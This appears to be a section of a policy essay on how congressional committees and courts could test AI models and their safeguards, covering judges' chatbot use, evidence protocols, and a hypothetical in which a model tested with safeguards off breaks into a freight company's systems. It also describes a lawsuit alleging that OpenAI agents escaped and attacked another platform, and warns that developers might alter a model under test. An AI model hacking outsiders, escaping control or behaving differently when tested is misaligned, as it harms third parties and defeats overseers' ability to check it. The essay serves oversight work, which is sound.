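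The SAFE AI Act needs only a short addition to serve overseers. It could require the government evaluators to run a reasonable number of tests each year for named committees, with half of the tests reserved for the senior minority members, and to send the full transcripts to GAO. The sponsors have asked for comments, so this is a good time to propose it. Congress often orders agencies to conduct studies and report the results, which gives it a reply if the executive objects that Congress is directing executive employees.

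Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it was signed. If the president signed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not start until July 2028. GAO could begin sooner, because it already has a legal right to most agency records. If CAISI has tested Anthropic's safeguards, GAO could ask for the test transcripts now, and it would have to keep them as confidential as CAISI does.

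## What could a court borrow?

A federal court that wants to test an AI model has two advantages over a congressional committee. A judge can enforce the terms, and an existing rule covers testing. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34 lets one side "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic material that the other side holds, so a judge could order a developer to let an expert run its model to gather evidence for a lawsuit.

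A judge might also want a capable model's help in understanding technical evidence, such as an attack log thousands of pages long. But the parties may never see the judge's questions or the model's answers.

### When a judge uses a chatbot

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had used chatbots to prepare. In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research in a securities case against CorMedix. The resulting order attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit AI Use After Rulings Are Flagged* (2025). In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity to help draft an order that paused a state ban on diversity programs in public schools. The order misquoted the state law and mentioned people who were not part of the case, according to Broadband Breakfast's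 *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*.

In letters that October, Judges Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) each blamed human error, saying that staff had posted an early draft without the usual checks. Neals had banned such use of AI only verbally, and has now put the ban in writing. Wingate has a second clerk review every draft and attaches printed copies of the cases it cites.

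Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, had asked both judges to put the original orders back on the public docket, according to the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Both declined because they did not want anyone to rely on the faulty text. Grassley had the better argument, because a court can mark an order as withdrawn and still keep it public.

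Lawyers in both cases caught the mistakes because anyone can look up a case or a statute. If a judge privately relied on a chatbot's wrong explanation of an attack log, the lawyers could not catch the error that way.

American guidance on this is limited. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it had sent interim advice to all federal courts that July. Under that advice, judges should not delegate core functions, such as deciding cases. They should independently verify everything an AI tool produces and consider whether to disclose that they used one. The courts have not published the guidance, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. By September 2026 the judiciary's AI task force had made 30 recommendations, and it may produce more within a year.

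Judges' approaches to AI vary. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported that one magistrate judge in Florida used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had come up. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas said federal courts were "all operating on an ad hoc basis", according to MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) accepts AI for summaries and administrative work but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. It calls chatbots' legal reasoning unconvincing, which is probably out of date after a year of rapid progress. But it also requires judges to read the underlying documents themselves, and that rule makes sense however good the tools become.

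In October 2026 the judiciary added its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which allows AI to support judges' decisions but not to replace them. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off.

A less-restricted model would fit badly with such rules if the developer ran it and kept the judge's questions, which could reveal which way the judge was leaning. Giving the developer that information would be unacceptable in a case against it. If the judge used the public version instead, its filters might mean that the judge got a weaker model's explanation of malware.

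The simplest option is to have a court-appointed expert use the less-restricted model rather than the judge, because both sides can question an expert. If a judge does use a model directly for technical help, the parties should receive the questions and answers and have a chance to reply. Federal judges already follow a similar rule. Before consulting an outside expert on the law, they must tell the parties who will advise them and on what subject.

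Experts also need to be open about their own use of AI. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, recommended in October that expert witnesses declare any use of AI in enough detail for opponents and the court to test the evidence (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). A UK judge has since told experts to be transparent about it (So, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, 2026).

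### A break-in and a lawsuit

Suppose a developer tests a new model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off. Someone mistakenly leaves the test connected to the internet, and the model breaks into a freight company's systems and copies its customer records. The freight company sues for negligence, arguing that the safeguards would have stopped the break-in and that the developer was careless to switch them off.

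The freight company has to prove both points, so the developer may argue that its own safeguards would have failed. It would then gain if the safeguards did badly in a test, which is the opposite of a developer's usual incentive. The argument would be awkward for a business that sells those safeguards to customers, and more so if it had already told Congress that they would have worked, as Anthropic told Casar about its own incidents.

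Before any test, the judge, like the committee, has to settle which safeguards the claim is about. The developer would reasonably object to a comparison with the public version, since no careful company would try to measure hacking ability with that version's filters on. A fairer comparison is with looser safeguards, like those for approved security testers, which allow the exercise but should stop an attack on an outsider.

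The expert could then do three sets of 200 runs:

- without safeguards, from the start of the exercise, to confirm that the model still breaks out
- with the looser safeguards, from the start
- with the looser safeguards, from the saved record just before the break-in

Starting from the saved record produces many more attempted break-ins for the same money. But the expert would then miss a safeguard that works early in the exercise, so some runs also need to start from the beginning.

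A civil court usually asks only whether something is more likely than not, so it would need less testing than Congress would. If the model tries to break out in about a fifth of runs, 200 runs from the start would produce about 40 attempts. If the safeguards stopped 30 of them, the expert could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was between about 60% and 86%, and a jury could fairly conclude that the safeguards would probably have stopped this attack. If they stopped only 22, the range would be about 40% to 69%, which includes rates below 50%. The freight company has the burden of proof, so it would probably lose on this point unless it had other evidence.

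### The terms of the order

| Main terms | Existing practice |
|---|---|
| The judge appoints a neutral expert, who runs every test and declares any AI used to run or mark them. | Rule 706 experts; the Civil Justice Council's recommendation |
| Both sides agree on the main tests before anyone sees a result. | Agreed plans for tests that may destroy a product |
| The developer preserves the model, safeguards and settings from the day of the break-in until the last appeal ends. | The duty to preserve evidence |
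| Each side may privately give the expert up to 100 further runs. Both sides get the prompts and results afterwards. | The private hearings in which Libby's lawyers explained what they needed |
| Working attack code stays in a secure room. Each side's outside lawyers and approved experts may read it there. | Source-code protocols; attorneys' eyes only |
| The expert reports every result in enough detail for both sides to dispute how the expert counted it. | The summaries that replace classified documents; Britain's minimum disclosure |
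| The judge decides disputes over tests, and can punish breaches. | Review of a special master's findings; sanctions under protective orders |

Courts have long supervised tests on physical evidence. In *Mirchandani v. Home Depot* (2006), a case about a ladder, a federal judge in Maryland set out questions to ask before letting one side run a test that would damage the evidence. They include whether the test is necessary, whether a less destructive one would do, and whether the other side would lose its chance to present evidence. Unlike a test that cuts up a ladder, a test on a model can be repeated, so a party that dislikes a result can ask the expert to run it again instead of arguing about it.

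The term on private runs is the most debatable. In an ordinary lawsuit, a party can hire its own expert, run a test and generally keep a bad result to itself. The order above does not let either side withhold results from the neutral expert's tests. The developer cannot prepare for a question it has not seen, but neither side can ask 100 questions and show the judge only the best five answers. Each side does learn something about the other's strategy once the results arrive. This disclosure seems fair for a shared expert, and the freight company could still analyze the results in private.

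If the neutral expert uses AI to sort hundreds of transcripts, people should check a random sample by hand, and the two sides should agree on the sample size before the work starts. Each side could then check whether the AI had counted harmless network traffic as an attack.

A party might also try to submit an AI system's conclusions without an expert. For example, a developer could offer a model's finding that millions of other transcripts contained no similar attack. Under proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge would have to find that this evidence met the reliability standard for expert testimony, according to the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. That standard requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied.

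The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). A trial lawyers' association objected that the rule was too broad. In June 2026 the judiciary's rules committee sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. It was already more than three years from taking effect, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated. The judge in the freight company's case would have to do without the rule, but could require a witness whom the other side can question.

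### What if the developer changes the machine?

The model would stay on the developer's computers, since few judges would want to guard a copy. The developer could then alter what the expert is testing. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. Researchers found the difference when they measured emissions on the road.

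The freight company's expert should therefore work on machines set aside for the case, and the developer's engineers should be there only when the expert asks for them. At the start, the developer would give the court a digital fingerprint of each relevant file. Editing a file would change its fingerprint. An engineer would swear that these were the files in use on the day of the break-in.

The expert could check whether the preserved model behaves like the old one by giving it some of the prompts from the original log. Small differences would be normal, but if the old model broke into a network quickly and the preserved one could not, the expert should ask why. The expert should also compare how the safeguards perform with their logs from before the lawsuit, since this developer may want the safeguards to fail.

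These checks are good but not perfect, because a developer could have swapped the files before anyone took the fingerprint. Internal release records and the threat of sanctions would help expose a swap. A developer might also have deleted the old version innocently. The duty to preserve evidence normally begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a developer should expect one once it learns that its model has broken into someone else's systems.

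The developer can make repairs immediately, such as installing a better filter, as long as it keeps the old version. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the freight company generally could not use a later improvement to prove negligence.

### Who pays for the runs?

The main tests and both sides' private runs total 800 runs. At the $50 a run assumed in the committee's budget, they would cost $40,000. If the expert worked 400 hours at $500 an hour, that would add $200,000, bringing the total to $240,000. Half of that could be too much for a freight company that had lost $300,000 in the break-in.

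A judge can divide an appointed expert's fee unequally between the parties and later make the losing side reimburse the other. Here the developer should pay for the computing at cost and for most of the expert's fee until the case ends, partly because it controls the evidence. The limit on runs protects the developer from an opponent with no reason to economize, a legitimate worry that OpenAI had in the dispute over model inspection.

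Even if both sides get the same number of runs, the developer could still know more. It could run the model 10,000 times before the case started, learn which questions produced helpful answers, and give those questions to the expert. The order should require the developer to hand over its earlier tests of the same safeguards on similar tasks. If the developer wants to rely on a new test of its own, it should have to disclose every run, including the ones that went badly.

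For a very small claim, even this would cost too much. But if the model had broken into several companies, their lawsuits could share one set of tests. A judge could also let a later plaintiff use the results from an earlier case, as long as the developer could raise any real difference between the two attacks.

### What would an appeals court need?

Appeals judges generally do not gather new evidence. They read the trial record and ask whether the trial judge made a legal error or a clear factual mistake. A sentence like "the expert found the safeguards effective" would give them very little to review.

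The record should contain every prompt and answer, the settings, the expert's rules for counting an attempt, and the requests that the judge refused. The court should keep its own copy, with the attack code in a sealed part. If the judge used AI to understand the evidence, the record should include those questions and answers too. The developer has to keep the model until every appeal is over, because the appeals court might send the case back for a new trial. Storing the files should be cheap, but the developer would also need to keep the software that runs them and show that the software still works on whatever hardware the developer has by then.

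### When someone could go to prison

Suppose instead that prosecutors charge one of the developer's customers with the hacking, and the customer says the model did it unprompted. The order would need at least two changes.

The defendant should have their own expert, at public expense if necessary. Prosecutors should not automatically see the results of that expert's private tests, because nobody should have to help prove the case against them. The person who ran the prosecution's tests should testify. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited when prosecutors can present an absent analyst's findings through another expert.

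A criminal defendant can find it harder than a civil party to get access to the model. The developer is not a party to the prosecution, and a criminal subpoena usually has to identify specific, relevant evidence, while a civil lawsuit allows a broader search. A New Jersey appeals court dealt with a similar problem in *State v. Pickett* (2021), in which prosecutors relied on software that interprets mixed DNA samples. The court ordered the software's owner to let the defense examine its source code under a protective order. If a developer refused tests that the defendant needed, the judge could exclude the prosecution's evidence about the model. In a serious enough case, the judge could dismiss the charges, as judges can when the government will not disclose a classified document.

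### What the public should see

A decision about the freight company would matter to everyone who uses the same safeguards, so anyone should be able to read how many runs there were, what the expert asked the model to do, how often the safeguards stopped it and why the judge trusted the count. Those details wouldn't help a criminal much, but the court should seal the attack code because it would.

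The sealing order needs an end date. It could expire 90 days after the owner of the vulnerable software fixes the flaw, unless the judge finds that the code is still dangerous. A newspaper could ask the judge to open the file sooner. If a sealed transcript decided the case, the judge should say in public what it showed, even if the exact commands stay secret.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

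The freight company's judge would have to consider only one model and one attack. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits brought a much harder case in San Francisco Superior Court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that they want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They rely on a California law against unfair competition and say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers.

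The nonprofits allege five unlawful practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The evidence a judge could get varies a good deal from one practice to another.

| Alleged practice | Evidence a judge could obtain | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | Incident logs; testimony from victims | How often later models would do it |
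| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | Tests of a preserved model in a closed network | Whether a more capable model would escape |
| Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks | Tests with and without safeguards | How likely a catastrophe is outside the test |
| Letting AI systems improve themselves | Internal records of how much research AI does | How fast the improvement would continue |
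| Developing AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence | Training plans; executives' testimony | Whether and when a company would succeed |

A court could resolve much of the first row using the logs. The complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped in July and attacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out until days later. A judge can check both claims against dated records without running a model.

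Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also calls the companies' systems "black boxes" and alleges that no reliable method can control them. To support this, it relies heavily on executives' statements, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, and these show that its leaders took the danger seriously. But Amodei's figure is a personal estimate about AI as a whole, so a judge could not use it to work out how much danger one new model would add, or how much of that danger a court order would remove.

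The most ambitious part of the request concerns models that do not exist yet, so a neutral expert could only test today's models and predict from the results, and other good experts would disagree with the prediction. The companies will probably also argue that the claims fail even if every alleged fact is true, so the judge may never order a test.

If the case goes further, a narrower order would be easier to justify than a complete halt. The judge could require a company to preserve each new model, let an independent expert test it before release, and report specified failures to the court. Florida has asked for something closer to this in its own lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state sought a temporary order in September to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails. The motion was still pending in mid-November.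 Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after Florida filed the motion.

A judge may have to rule on a temporary order within weeks, while the freight company's tests could take months. The judge could begin with the incident logs and a short set of tests on current models, and limit the order to what that evidence supports.

The judge in San Francisco would also have trouble finding an AI assistant to help with the technical evidence, because the defendants make most of the leading American models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The safest choice would be a model the court could download and run on its own computers, so no defendant could read the judge's questions. The judge would still have to tell the parties which model the court was using.
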